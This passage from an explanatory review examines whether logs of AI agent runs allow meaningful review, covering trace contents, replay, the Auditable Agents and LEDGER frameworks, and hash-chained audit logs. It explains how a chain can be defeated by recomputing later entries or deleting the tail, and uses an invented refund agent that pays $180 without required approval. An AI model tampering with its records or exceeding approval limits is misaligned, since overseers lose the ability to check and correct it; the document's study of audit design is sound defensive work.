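# Auditability of AI system runs: whether reconstructing what happened enables meaningful review

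## What a run is, what its record holds, and what counts as meaningful review

An AI system is auditable if a person can reach a well-supported verdict, after the system has finished a task, on whether it did the task properly. This has become a practical concern because companies now let AI systems edit code, query databases, send email and issue payments, often over many steps with nobody watching. An agent is an AI system that works in steps, calling software tools and using their results to choose the next step. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the instruction to the final output. When a run goes wrong, somebody has to find out what happened, usually from whatever the developer or the user stored at the time. A reviewer may have that material and still be unable to judge the run from it.

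### How a run proceeds

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or pay anybody itself, so a surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, does that for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle between model and harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents follow the same basic pattern.

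The user types an instruction, such as a request to add a diagram to a file. The harness assembles a context, which is everything the model receives when it chooses a step, and sends it to the model. The context contains general instructions, definitions of the tools the model may call, a message about which folders it may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, the current working directory, and finally the user's new instruction. The model then produces either an answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints the file. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes the command, appends the result to the context and sends the whole context to the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before that point, and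 that the main output is often the code the agent has changed on the user's machine rather than the closing message.

The harness normally only appends to the context, so the last context of a short run contains nearly all of the run. In a long run, the context can outgrow the amount of text the model can take in at once. Codex therefore compacts the conversation past a certain length, replacing the old context with a shorter one that includes an encrypted item the user cannot read. The user also cannot read the full reasoning that a model writes before or between its actions, because Codex receives only a summary and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's server can open. The server adds its own system message and arranges the opening items of the context, so even a user who stores everything on their own machine may not have the exact text that the model received.

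### What a record holds and what it leaves out

The record of a run is everything stored about it, in any form. The trace is the part that shows a reader the steps in order. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected traces that are about as complete as traces get. For each step, they kept the complete input, the output and, where available, the raw log of each tool call with its arguments and results. For each run, they kept the task, the prompts, the list of tools and the system's own code. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026), a framework for scoring agents from their traces, also records changes in the agent's environment and, "when available", reasoning text. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for tracing software, has fields for the agent's version, the model's name and settings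 such as temperature, which governs how much chance enters the model's choices. Approvals also belong in the record; *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) counts owners, approvals and waivers as part of an audit trail, alongside the technical events.

Few records hold all of this. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and timing, but fewer keep reasoning text or the permissions under which the agent acted. They explain that inputs and outputs pass through points where software can copy them, but someone has to deliberately expose the reasoning or attach the permission to the action. If no one does, the missing part can only be guessed at later. Records also differ between frameworks because, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out, agent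 developers share no common trace format.

Some of the gaps are deliberate. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs by default, and developers have to turn on the storage of tool arguments and results themselves. This is reasonable because the texts are large and often contain personal data, and regulation may restrict who can keep them. But a developer who keeps the defaults gets a list of tool names and times without the content. (OpenTelemetry has moved these definitions to a separate repository, where the defaults may differ.) *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call without the query or the data that came back. In the paper's terms, the log covers the action, but nobody can recover from it what the agent asked for.

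Chen and colleagues measured how such omissions affect automated fault-finding. They gave an automated fault-finder the traces of 220 failed runs and tested whether it could identify the decisive step. It was right 30% of the time with full traces and 17% of the time without the inputs and run-level information. Its failure to identify the step in 70% of cases even with full traces matters as much as the drop. They also examined 184 failure cases from an earlier collection, which held only the agents' outputs, and judged that a developer could not reliably locate the fault in at least 21% of them.

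Wrong entries in a record are harder to spot than missing ones, which leave a gap that a careful reader may notice. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, examined the records of 2,957 runs on synthetic financial tasks and found two kinds of wrong entry. When the software could not find a decision in the model's text, it filled in a default, and the stored records do not distinguish these defaults from decisions the model wrote. The logs also showed a temperature of zero for the Anthropic models, although the requests had not set a temperature.

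Records also expire. GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, deletes public logs after at most 90 days. In *GH-AWTrace*, Khelifi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected GitHub logs of agents doing recurring chores such as sorting bug reports. They could download 1,633,215 archives from 2,453,263 runs inside that window, and 562,877 of those archives contained any files. Most of the empty archives probably came from runs with only skipped jobs, since this was true of 2,699 of the 2,900 checked. Archives with files can also be incomplete. In the cases the team examined closely, the log includes the location and size of the prompt file but not the full prompt.

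### An invented example: the $180 refund

In an invented example, a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer asks for $180 back. The agent retrieves the shop's policy page, which requires a manager's approval for refunds above $100, and then pays the refund. The trace has five steps.

| Step | Time | Entry in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:07 | Request received: refund of $180 for a damaged lamp |
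| 2 | 14:02:09 | Tool call: search policy pages for "refund rules" |
| 3 | 14:02:10 | Tool result: one page found, "Refund policy" |
| 4 | 14:02:14 | Tool call: issue payment of $180 |
| 5 | 14:02:15 | Tool result: payment completed; run ends |

A week later, a manager reads this trace alongside the policy page. She cannot establish that the run broke the rule, although it looks like a clear breach.

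She does not know which version of the page the agent saw, because step 3 contains the page's title but not its text. If a colleague edited the page during the week, the limit may have been $200 when the agent fetched it, in which case the payment was allowed.

She also does not know whether anyone approved. The trace contains no approval, either because nobody gave one or because somebody clicked a button in the payment system, which writes to a different log. Nian and colleagues formalize this problem. Checking a rule such as "tool X requires prior user approval" against a record can give three results: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the record has too little information to tell. If no entry has a field for approvals, the result is always undecidable, however many other events the record holds. One remedy is in *Agentao* (2026), a harness design that calls for an entry with the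 permission decision for every tool call an agent attempts, including calls the harness refuses.

She also can't tell from the trace why the agent made the payment. It may have overlooked the rule, mistaken a line in the customer's message for approval, or followed a note in its memory that exempted this customer. Each cause would need a different fix. Stored reasoning text would provide an explanation, but experiments would be needed to test whether it was true.

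### Reading, reconstructing and re-executing

So far the manager has only read the record and taken its entries as they stand. Reconstruction takes more work, because it means rebuilding the sequence of the run and the context of each step from the record. She would have to find the page's revision history, pick out the text that was live at 14:02:10, search the payment system's log for an approval, and compare both with step 4. If the record is a plain list of events, she has to do all of this herself. *LEDGER* (2026), which presents a tool for linking an agent's claims to the evidence for them, states: "Visibility, however, is not the same as auditability." A reader may see every event without being able to tell which ones bear on the conclusion in doubt.

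Re-execution means running the system again from the same starting point to see whether it does the same thing. Suppose the manager tries it, and this time the agent stops and asks for approval. She now knows that the agent can follow the rule, but not what happened the week before, because agents vary from one execution to the next and the new run fetched today's page. If the agent had paid again, the shop would also have lost another $180. Khatchadourian accordingly separates a live rerun, in which the agent calls the real tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the experimenter supplies frozen responses. Even in a controlled replay, the agent may request something for which nobody stored a response.

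According to *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026), tracing how a process reached a result requires stored information on the input, the outside interactions, the check that a person or system applied, and the resulting state, but does not require the model to repeat itself. This matters because an agent's decisions on a given run are often impossible to reproduce later, as *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns. A rerun can still help fill gaps in the record. Chen and colleagues recovered the missing inputs of one old failure case by running the original system again. This seems safe for fixed instructions but less so for messages that the agents composed during the run.

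The word "replay" blurs these distinctions because its meaning varies between sources. Khatchadourian uses it to mean repeated execution under stated conditions. *AgentReplay* (2026), a tool for measuring how fast servers handle agents, reissues the recorded calls without the agent making any choices. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores stored model responses and tool results up to a chosen checkpoint, without calling the model or the tools, and runs everything after it live.

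### Four tests of meaningful review

Auditability is a property of the system and its record, and Nian and colleagues divide it into five conditions that the record and its safeguards must meet. Review is a human activity and needs a separate standard. Here, review counts as meaningful to the extent that it passes four tests, each of which can be measured in a study.

Meaningful review first requires correct verdicts on both good and bad runs. If five of 100 refunds broke the rules, a reviewer who passes all 100 is right 95 times but catches no breaches. Rejecting all 100 would catch all five breaches but hold up 95 honest customers. A single accuracy figure can therefore be badly misleading, so evaluating a reviewer requires separate figures for the share of bad runs caught and the share of good runs let through.

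The reviewer's confidence should also match that accuracy. About 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence should be right. This matters because people recheck the verdicts they feel unsure about, so a mistaken verdict held with certainty is likely to go unchecked. On the refund trace above, a well-calibrated manager would give a verdict with low confidence or say that the trace does not settle the question.

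At an assumed ten minutes per log, one person would need about 94,000 hours to read the 562,877 non-empty archives in Khelifi and colleagues' collection. But among the 6,040 workflows that left any logs in the 90 days, the median left 16, which someone could read in under three hours. Whether human review is practical depends heavily on how often the agent runs and how long its traces are.

Finally, the verdict has to come early enough to change something. The manager can stop the payment while it is pending. A week later, she may be able to recover the money, and she can still correct the agent's instructions before the next customer writes in. Nian and colleagues define a measure of the time between a violation and the finding that it occurred, but under their definition a system can count as auditable even if that time is long. For the shop, a correct verdict is worth much less after a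 thousand further refunds than on the first day.

Each study in the later sections measures only some of these four things. For example, all 220 runs in Chen and colleagues' experiment had failed, and the fault-finder had that information, so the accuracy figures don't measure how often it would find fault with a run that had gone well.

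## Conceptual arguments: why a complete record may still not be reviewable

Guidance for companies that deploy agents often comes close to equating auditability with reconstruction. On this view, an agent is auditable if authorised people can reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. Developers therefore have to log inputs, tool calls, outputs and, where possible, reasoning text, and protect the log against tampering. The guidance may cover whether people can understand the log under a separate heading, such as legibility, so an agent could count as auditable even if no one can understand its log.

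There are good reasons to focus on logging. Nobody can review what wasn't recorded, and engineers can build and test a logging system, whereas they can't build a competent reviewer. But verifying that a log entry is genuine is different from verifying that the recorded action was right. In the refund example, a perfect log would let a reviewer confirm that the agent paid $180 at 14:02:14, but she might still be unable to tell whether it should have.

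The opposing view is that a complete record can still leave a reviewer unable to reach a verdict. The facts she needs may be buried among thousands of others, or the record may lack the standard for judging them. Scholars made versions of this argument about automated systems in general before companies began deploying today's agents.

### Earlier arguments about transparency

*Seeing without knowing*, a 2018 article on algorithmic accountability, criticises the common assumption that seeing inside a system produces insight, and that this insight gives people the knowledge they need to govern it. It lists ten limitations of this transparency ideal, several of which apply directly to logs.

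A disclosure can be so large that the important items are hard to find, sometimes by accident and sometimes because the discloser wants them to be. The article gives the example of an organisation that answers a request for its records by printing all of them. The response is complete, but the recipient has to search hundreds of reams of paper by hand. A log with 40,000 entries can be hard to review for the same reason, even if nobody intended it. Transparency also leaves recipients with the work of finding the information, interpreting it and deciding whether it matters, and it achieves little if nobody can act on what they find.

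These objections apply to some reviewers more than others. The shop's manager can change the refund agent's instructions the same afternoon, so the objection about power hardly affects her. It does affect a customer who was denied a refund and receives the same log. The volume of the log is a problem for both.

The article recommends looking across a system, at its connections to people and institutions, rather than only inside it. This fits the refund case well, because the verdict depends on the shop's policy and on who may approve a payment, neither of which is a fact about the model. The article draws on history and theory to give good reasons to think that seeing a system is not enough to judge it. However, it does not measure how often people misjudge a system whose records they can see in full, so it does not show that they usually do.

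*Outlining Traceability* (2021) defines traceability as requiring both a log of what a system did and an account of how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Suppose the shop's owner had decided in the spring that the agent should immediately pay all claims under $200, because she was losing customers over slow refunds, but nobody had updated the policy page. A perfect record of the run would show a payment that contradicts the page, but it would not include the owner's decision, which changes the verdict and would be in an email from months earlier.

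Also in 2021, Cobbe, Lee and Singh proposed reviewability as a framework for automated decision-making, drawing on administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of officials. They divide the decision process into its technical and organisational parts and ask what records a meaningful review of each part would need. A designer who had started from the review, by asking in advance how a manager would check a $180 refund, would have noticed that the log needed the text of the policy page and an entry for approvals.

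### The five conditions in "Auditable Agents"

Nian and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a formal framework for agents. Their running example is a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email contained information it should not have. The company has to find out what happened, whether the agent complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

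They define accountability as the goal that an auditor can determine whether the system complied and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is the property that makes this possible, because the system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Their central claim is that an agent system can't be accountable without being auditable. They do not claim that auditability is enough for accountability. Under their definitions, accountability also requires that an auditor can reach the verdict from the record.

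They write the verdict as a list with five slots, *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*):

- *s* is the action under audit. In the refund case, this is the payment of $180.
- *c* is the context in which the action occurred, including the policy page the agent retrieved and any approval.
- *ν* is the finding, either "comply" or "violate", under a stated policy.
- *r* is the chain of responsibility, which runs from the payment tool back through the agent to the person on whose behalf it acted.
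- *σ* is the guarantee that nobody has altered the record.

Each slot needs its own condition, and each condition has two measures.

| Condition | Slot | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | *s* | Share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record; average share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action (record fidelity) |
| Lifecycle coverage | *c* | Share of the run's phases that the record covers; total length of the phases it misses |
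| Policy checkability | *ν* | Share of policies that the record can decide; delay between a violation and the moment the record can reveal it |
| Responsibility attribution | *r* | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | *σ* | Strength of protection on a four-level scale; time needed to verify the protection |

The measures come in pairs because a record can score well on one and badly on the other. A log that shows a database call without the query has full coverage but low fidelity. A record that covers 90% of a run's phases may be missing one step or a thousand.

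Lifecycle coverage is perhaps the least obvious of the conditions. Suppose the record of the email case contains the query and the sent email, but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a modified version. An auditor can't tell from this record whether it was an ordinary run or a retry that got around the policy. Gaps in the record can also hide who was responsible. If one agent delegates a task to a second agent, which uses another company's add-on to fetch sensitive data, a log of the second agent's call does not show who started the chain.

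The scale for evidence integrity starts at level zero, where anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level one, the system only allows additions. At level two, each entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data, that links it to its neighbours, so changing one entry breaks the links after it. Level three adds digital signatures that an outsider can check. Signing a log does not prove that it was intact beforehand or that its entries are true. In some of Khatchadourian's financial runs, software filled in a default where it failed to find the model's decision, and a signature would preserve that wrong entry.

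Nian and colleagues count a run as auditable when seven of the ten measures meet thresholds chosen for the deployment, but they do not say how to choose the thresholds. Detection delay, the length of the responsibility chain and verification time are left out of this test because Nian and colleagues treat them as descriptions of an audit's quality and burden. Verification time covers only checking that the record is intact. None of the ten measures covers the hours a person spends reading the record, although affordable cost is one of the tests of meaningful review.

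The refund trace shows how the scores can mislead. Assume that nobody approved the payment, so the only policy-relevant actions are looking up the policy and paying. Both appear in the trace, so coverage is 100%. Assume also that the lookup needs three fields (query, returned text and time) and the payment needs four (amount, recipient, time and result). The trace lacks the returned text and the recipient, so record fidelity is the average of 67% and 75%, or about 71%. If the shop starts logging the recipient, fidelity rises to 83%, but the manager still doesn't know what the policy page said.

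The calculation also assumed that nobody had approved the payment in another system, which the manager does not know. If somebody had, the run had three relevant actions and coverage was 67%. An experimenter who knows everything that happened in a run can compute these measures, but a reviewer who has only the record often can't. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this for lifecycle coverage, where their measure can't distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, but call the problem open.

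### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

The framework's main formal result concerns structural policies, which are rules that a program can check, such as the approval rule for refunds. Each such policy *π* has a set of required fields, *F*. Some steps of the run, including any approval steps, could supply evidence about the policy. The proposition is that if even one field in *F* appears in none of those steps' records, the result for *π* is undecidable. This follows because a policy is decidable only if the recovered fields together include all of *F*.

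This result follows almost directly from the definition of "decidable", and Nian and colleagues say it isn't deep. It matters in practice because developers fix a log's format before they know what questions people will use it to answer, and a single omission then makes a whole class of rules undecidable for every run.

Suppose the $100 limit was in force on the day of the refund. Checking the refund against the rule requires the amount, the time of payment, and who approved it and when, if anyone did. The trace contains the amount and the payment time but has no approval field. The table shows how the result changes if the shop adds one.

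| What the record holds about approval | Result |
|---|---|
| No approval field in any entry | Undecidable |
| "Approved by manager, 13:58" | Complied |
| "No approval requested" | Broke the rule |
| "Approved by manager, 14:05" | Broke the rule, because the payment went out at 14:02 |
| Approval field present but empty | Depends on what the software means by an empty field |

The last row shows that adding the field is not quite enough. If the software leaves the field empty both when nobody approved and when it failed to reach the payment system, the manager still cannot tell which happened. The shop has to record explicitly that nobody approved.

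The proposition also requires more than a sensible reader would. If the refund had been for $80, the amount alone would show that the agent did not need approval. But with approval among the required fields, the proposition would still make the case undecidable. Letting the required fields depend on the case would fix this, but whoever writes the policy would then have to work out in advance which facts settle which cases.

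Whether a rule is decidable also depends on the record. The manager may find the approval in the payment system's log, and adding that log to her evidence would make the rule decidable. If no system stored the approval and it left no other trace, later analysis can't recover it.

For rules of this kind, reconstructing a run is nearly enough to audit it. Once a trustworthy record has all the fields, a program can compute the verdict without anyone reading the log. But someone still has to choose the rule. If the agent retrieved an outdated page with a limit of $200, it complied with the policy it saw and broke the one in force. The record can contain both versions, but the manager has to decide which one to check against. She needs the policy in force to find out whether the shop lost money it should have kept, and the page the agent saw to find out whether the agent follows instructions.

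Many rules are not structural. Nian and colleagues give the example that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer, and they leave such rules outside the framework. The shop might likewise require the agent to refund only believable claims. Even with a complete record, including the customer's message, the photograph of the broken lamp and her whole order history, two careful managers might disagree about whether her claim is believable, because that depends on a person's judgement.

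Nian and colleagues state that they have not used the framework to carry out a complete audit, from evidence to verdict, on a single deployed system. They support it with separate measurements of security flaws, logging and recovery.

### Whether record fidelity captures interpretability

Nian and colleagues conclude that the framework does not need a sixth condition. They argue that timeliness is already part of policy checkability, and that privacy limits how people may collect evidence but is not part of auditability itself. They write that interpretability is "largely captured by Record Fidelity". The two views of auditability differ most clearly on interpretability.

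The claim is partly correct. The necessary fields are defined as the smallest set that lets someone reconstruct an action's externally meaningful effect. Even an expert can't interpret an entry that lacks those fields, so better fidelity removes one reason reviewers fail to understand a record.

But fidelity measures only whether the necessary fields are present, and records are often hard to review for other reasons. Imagine two records of the refund run that both contain every necessary field. The first lists the five steps in order, in plain English. The second has the same five entries scattered among 40,000 status messages, uses numeric codes for the tools, and doesn't show which approval belongs to which payment. If a reader can look up the codes and match the entries with enough effort, both records have a fidelity of 100%. The manager could judge the run from the first record in a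 minute. With the second, she might need a day and might match the payment to the wrong approval.

The status messages would not lower any of the seven scores that decide whether a run is auditable, because the definition does not penalize irrelevant material. A developer who aims only to meet the thresholds therefore has no reason to leave anything out, even though *Seeing without knowing* describes printed records in which irrelevant material hides important facts.

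One could reasonably defend the framework as defining a property of systems and leaving the reader's work to auditing. On that reading, though, a high score can't show that a review will be correct, well calibrated or affordable. How well people understand a record also depends on who they are, what question they are trying to answer and how much time they have, so someone has to test the record with readers.

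### LEDGER: organising the record around claims

If two records with the same contents can differ so much in use, rearranging a record might make it easier to review. *LEDGER* presents a tool built on this idea. An ordinary trace lists events in the order they happened, but a reviewer often starts at the end, with a claim the agent made. She wants to know what supports the claim, which file contains the evidence, what action produced that file and whether anything checked it. Working this out from a flat log takes longer as the run grows.

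The tool runs alongside an agent and builds a three-layer graph. The bottom layer, Trace Records, preserves messages, tool calls, results and timing. The prototype works with Codex and collects these records through hooks, small programs that run at fixed moments such as just before or after a tool call. It also copies the session's transcript, because the hooks may miss some events. An ordinary parser then sorts the transcript into standard record types and flags rows it does not recognise.

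The middle layer groups closely related records into Evidence Nodes. For example, a command and its output form one node, and each file, table or plot that the agent used or produced has its own node. The top layer groups Evidence Nodes into Workflow Nodes, which represent phases of the task: context, plan, inspection, execution, validation and claim.

Typed links connect the nodes. There are six types:

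- *frames*: a requirement or plan sets the context for later work.
- *uses*: a piece of work takes a file or other resource as input.
- *produces*: a piece of work creates or changes a file or output.
- *informs*: a result shapes a later analysis or action.
- *checked_by*: a later validation step checks a change or result.
- *supports*: evidence justifies a claim or decision.

In one of the paper's two case studies, the agent was asked to clean a file of hourly air-quality readings and describe the typical daily pattern of the main pollutants. A reviewer who starts from the final claim about that pattern first reaches the report, the summary table and the plot, and can then trace them back to the script that created them. The script failed on its first run because it called a function that depended on missing software. The agent patched the script, ran it again successfully and previewed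 the outputs. Further back, the reviewer finds that the agent first inspected the file, looking at sample rows and counting them before it wrote any code.

The graph also places a table of missing values next to the results. The file uses a special convention for missing readings, and an agent that treated those entries as real measurements would get the wrong hourly averages, though the final plot might look normal. The reviewer can check for this mistake in the table, but she has to know that the mistake is possible and open the table.

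In the second case study, the agent had to add a function to NetworkX, a software library for working with networks. The function finds a shortest path through given points in a given order. The first version passed the tests. The agent then checked how the library's existing functions handle points that don't exist, added a safeguard and wrote another test for it. The finished code contains a single function, and the agent reports one passing test run in its closing message. But the graph shows the two stages separately, so a reviewer can see which test covered which behaviour.

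Fixed parsing rules produce only the bottom layer. A second AI system, the tracer agent, reads the Trace Records and decides how to group them into Evidence Nodes and Workflow Nodes, what kind each node is and which links connect them. The paper states that these decisions can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. These flaws matter most for *supports* links, because the reviewer often has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. In the refund case, a tracer might add a *supports* link between the policy page and the payment because the refund agent read the page just before paying, even though the page required an approval that the agent never sought. A manager who relied on that link would pass the run despite the missing approval.

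A missing link could do even more damage than a wrong one. A reviewer can open both ends of a wrong link and see that they don't fit, but she has little reason to look for contrary evidence that the tracer left unconnected. The tool keeps the original records and the tracer's logs available so that reviewers can check the graph, but the more they check, the less time the graph saves them. The paper proposes replacing the tracer's guesses with directly recorded facts where possible, for instance by having software log which file each command read. It also proposes building the graph repeatedly from the same session to see whether it comes out the same.

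The evidence in *LEDGER* is the two Codex sessions, which show that the tool can build such graphs and that the graphs contain paths from claims to evidence. The paper reports no test with readers, does not compare the graph with a flat log, and does not measure how long a review takes or how often reviewers reach the right verdict. Before finishing each session, the agent fixed the problems the paper describes, so neither session tests whether the graph would help a reviewer catch a wrong final result.

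## System tests: how completely a run can be rebuilt

To make a run possible to reconstruct, software has to record each step while the agent is working, because some of what the agent saw may no longer exist an hour later. Somebody then has to keep the record intact until a reviewer needs it. Engineers have built systems for both jobs, but they have mostly measured how fast these systems are, and less often how much of a run a reviewer could rebuild with them.

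### Capturing each step

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, put the cycle between model and harness into symbols. At round *r* the agent has a state *S*ᵣ, which includes the user's goal, the conversation so far, its memory, its tools and the condition of the outside world, *E*ᵣ. The harness turns part of this state into the context, and the model produces an output *Y*ᵣ. The round then continues as follows:

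- *A*ᵣ = Parse(*Y*ᵣ). The harness reads the output as an action, such as a call to the payment tool.
- *O*ᵣ = ℰ(*A*ᵣ; *E*ᵣ). The outside world, in its condition at that moment, responds to the action, and the agent receives the response as an observation.
- *S*ᵣ₊₁ = Update(*S*ᵣ, *Y*ᵣ, *A*ᵣ, *O*ᵣ). The harness updates the state for the next round.

Parsing and updating are ordinary code, so a reviewer with the same version of that code can often recompute what it did. She cannot recompute the model's output or the world's response, so the record has to contain both. She may not be able to recompute even the ordinary code's behavior if it depended on timing, for example if the harness retried a call because a server was slow. Hydari and Iqbal therefore recommend logging every stage, including the finished context, retries and the results of any safety checks.

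Where the software makes its copy also matters.

| Item | Where the software can copy it | What a copy made elsewhere may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Context | In the harness, just before it goes to the model | Instructions the harness added and text it cut |
| Model's output | In the harness, before parsing | Text the parser dropped or replaced with a default |
| Tool call | Between the harness and the tool | The arguments as the tool received them |
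| Tool result | Where it returns, and again where it enters the context | Cuts the harness made before the model saw it |
| Approval | In the system where the person clicks | Who approved, and when |

Storing the whole context at every step of a long run takes a lot of storage. Suppose a run has 50 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the context. Storing the whole context at every step takes 1,275,000 tokens, while storing each addition once takes 50,000. Developers therefore have a good reason to store only the additions, which works as long as the harness only appends to the context.

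Rebuilding the context by adding up the stored additions stops working when the harness shortens the context. Suppose a refund agent reads the policy page at step 3 of a long run, the harness drops the page at step 30, and the agent pays a refund at step 40. A reviewer who adds up the stored additions will include the page in the context for step 40. She will conclude that the agent ignored a rule on the page, when the rule was no longer in its context. To avoid this, the harness has to record when it shortened the context and what text it substituted for the old text.

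Memory causes a similar problem. Suppose that at 14:02 a note in the agent's memory exempted this customer from approval, and the agent rewrote the note that evening. The memory file now holds only the new text. The harness could save every version of the file, but it is safer to copy the note into the record each time the model receives it, because a saved version doesn't show whether the model received the note.

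Better software on the user's side can't recover reasoning text that a provider withholds. If the user stores the encrypted block that Codex receives, the provider might decrypt it later, but until then the reviewer has only the summary.

*Proof of Execution* (2026) describes a prototype that stores tool responses and retrieved documents so that a reviewer can replay a run. The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per execution in preliminary tests on one machine. The paper's storage figures leave out the responses and documents, which probably take up most of the space.

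### Hash chains and what an edit breaks

A reviewer also needs to know whether anyone has changed the record since the run. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a hash-chained log format, which links each entry to the one before it with this formula:

prev_hash(*N*) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(*N* − 1))))

JCS first writes the previous entry in a standard form, so the same content always gives the same characters. SHA-256 then computes a fingerprint of those characters, and hex writes it as 64 letters and digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so its field for this fingerprint is empty. Here is a three-entry chain for a refund, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters.

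| Entry | Content | Stored fingerprint of the previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run starts | none | 4f1a |
| 2 | Pay $180 | 4f1a | b27c |
| 3 | Payment completed | b27c | 90de |

Suppose somebody changes $180 to $80 in entry 2. The fingerprint of entry 2 changes, say to 1e63, but entry 3 still contains the old one, b27c. A program that checks the chain will find the mismatch at entry 3 and flag the log. The reviewer learns that someone has tampered with the record, but she can't recover the original amount from the fingerprint.

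A more careful editor would also replace b27c with 1e63 in entry 3. That changes the fingerprint of entry 3, but no later entry records the old one, so the chain passes the check. In a longer log the editor would have to recompute every later entry, which a program can do quickly. A hash chain therefore reveals an edit only if the editor can't rewrite the rest of the log or someone else has kept a copy of a later fingerprint.

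In Sharif's format, the agent can sign each entry with a private key. This makes entries harder to rewrite, because nobody without the key can produce a valid signature for an altered entry. But the shop runs the agent, so a dishonest administrator there may well have the key.

Deleting the last entries is easier still. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) presents a system for agents that work across organisations and reports a short test of its signed, chained log. The check detected forged signatures and changes to an entry's identity, model, time, tool or arguments. It did not detect entries deleted from the end, because nothing in the log showed how long it should be. Sharif's format has a closing entry that would reveal such a deletion, but this entry is only recommended, and a missing one might also mean that the agent crashed.

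The usual defence is to give an outsider the latest fingerprint at regular intervals. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) compares several ways of doing this, including a time-stamping service, a public log and a blockchain. It favours the blockchain, its own design, on the grounds that any party can check the record without agreeing in advance on whom to trust. It also rates this option the most expensive per event.

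To protect privacy, Sharif's format stores fingerprints of tool arguments, tool results and reasoning text instead of the texts themselves, which can make a run harder to review. If the shop has kept every revision of its policy page, the manager can compute the fingerprint of each one and see which matches the result the agent received, provided that she can reproduce the tool's response character for character. If the shop has deleted the revision the agent saw, she can't use the fingerprint to find out what it said.

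The document is also only a proposal by one author, Sharif. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. "Standards Track" in its header describes only its intended status, so companies that adopt the format are not following an IETF standard. Its text allows citation only as work in progress, and this version had an expiry date of 29 September 2026.

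### What protection costs

Developers might leave records unprotected because they expect protection to slow the agent down. Nian and colleagues tested whether it does, using Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Aegis intercepts each tool call, extracts the text from its arguments, checks it for signs of danger and applies the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or sends it to a person for approval, and writes a signed, hash-chained record.

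Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 1% of calls took more than 23.1 milliseconds. At the median rate, 50 tool calls would add about 0.4 seconds in total, while a single model call takes 1 to 30 seconds by the paper's estimate. The 8.3 milliseconds covers the extraction, a round trip to the Aegis server, the danger check and the rules. The paper gives no separate figure for signing.

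Results from other systems suggest that signing accounts for little of it. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) timed the cryptographic operations separately. The table's other figures come from the systems described above.

| Source | What the timing covers | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Nian and colleagues | Intercepting and checking one tool call | 8.3 ms (median) |
| *Proof of Execution* | Permission decision, recording and sealing | about 2.7 ms |
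| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All checks on a request with one tool call | about 0.17 ms |
| *Authenticated Workflows* | Creating one signature | about 0.10 ms |
| *Authenticated Workflows* | Updating the hash chain | under 0.015 ms |
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Integrity protection for one event | about 0.05 ms |

These teams used different machines and timed different work, so the table can't rank the systems. Its timings do show that speed is a poor reason to leave a log unprotected. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, full protection raised the size of an entry from 272 to 512 bytes. That is still tiny, but 512 bytes can't hold a policy page, so keeping the content a reviewer needs may take much more space than protecting the entry.

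The developers of these systems also ran the tests. Nian and colleagues state that all their evidence comes from tools they built themselves and that independent replication would strengthen it. The same caution applies to their other results for Aegis. It blocked all 48 attacks in a set the team had put together and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

### Joining records from several parties

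In the refund case, the shop holds the agent's log, the payment company holds the approval log, and the exact text the model received may exist only on the model provider's server. The manager has to combine these records.

Suppose the payment company's log shows an approval at 14:02:12, two seconds before the payment in the agent's log. If the payment company's clock is three seconds behind the agent's, the approval actually came after the payment. Even if both logs were signed and intact, a reviewer would not know whether the agent had waited for permission. A hash chain fixes the order of entries within one log, but not across logs. It would help if each approval came with a number that the agent had to include in its payment call, because then the payment could not have come first.

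Sharif's format links the logs of agents that split their work. Each parallel path gets its own chain, and the parent's log must name the chain it started. A reviewer can follow these links if every party uses the format and hands over its logs. Nian and colleagues found it hard to trace responsibility even with their own software, Aegis, because it records which agent made a call but not the whole sequence of delegation that led to it. They list as an open problem how several parties, each with part of a trace, could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the complete record.

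### Recovering who wrote what when the logs are missing

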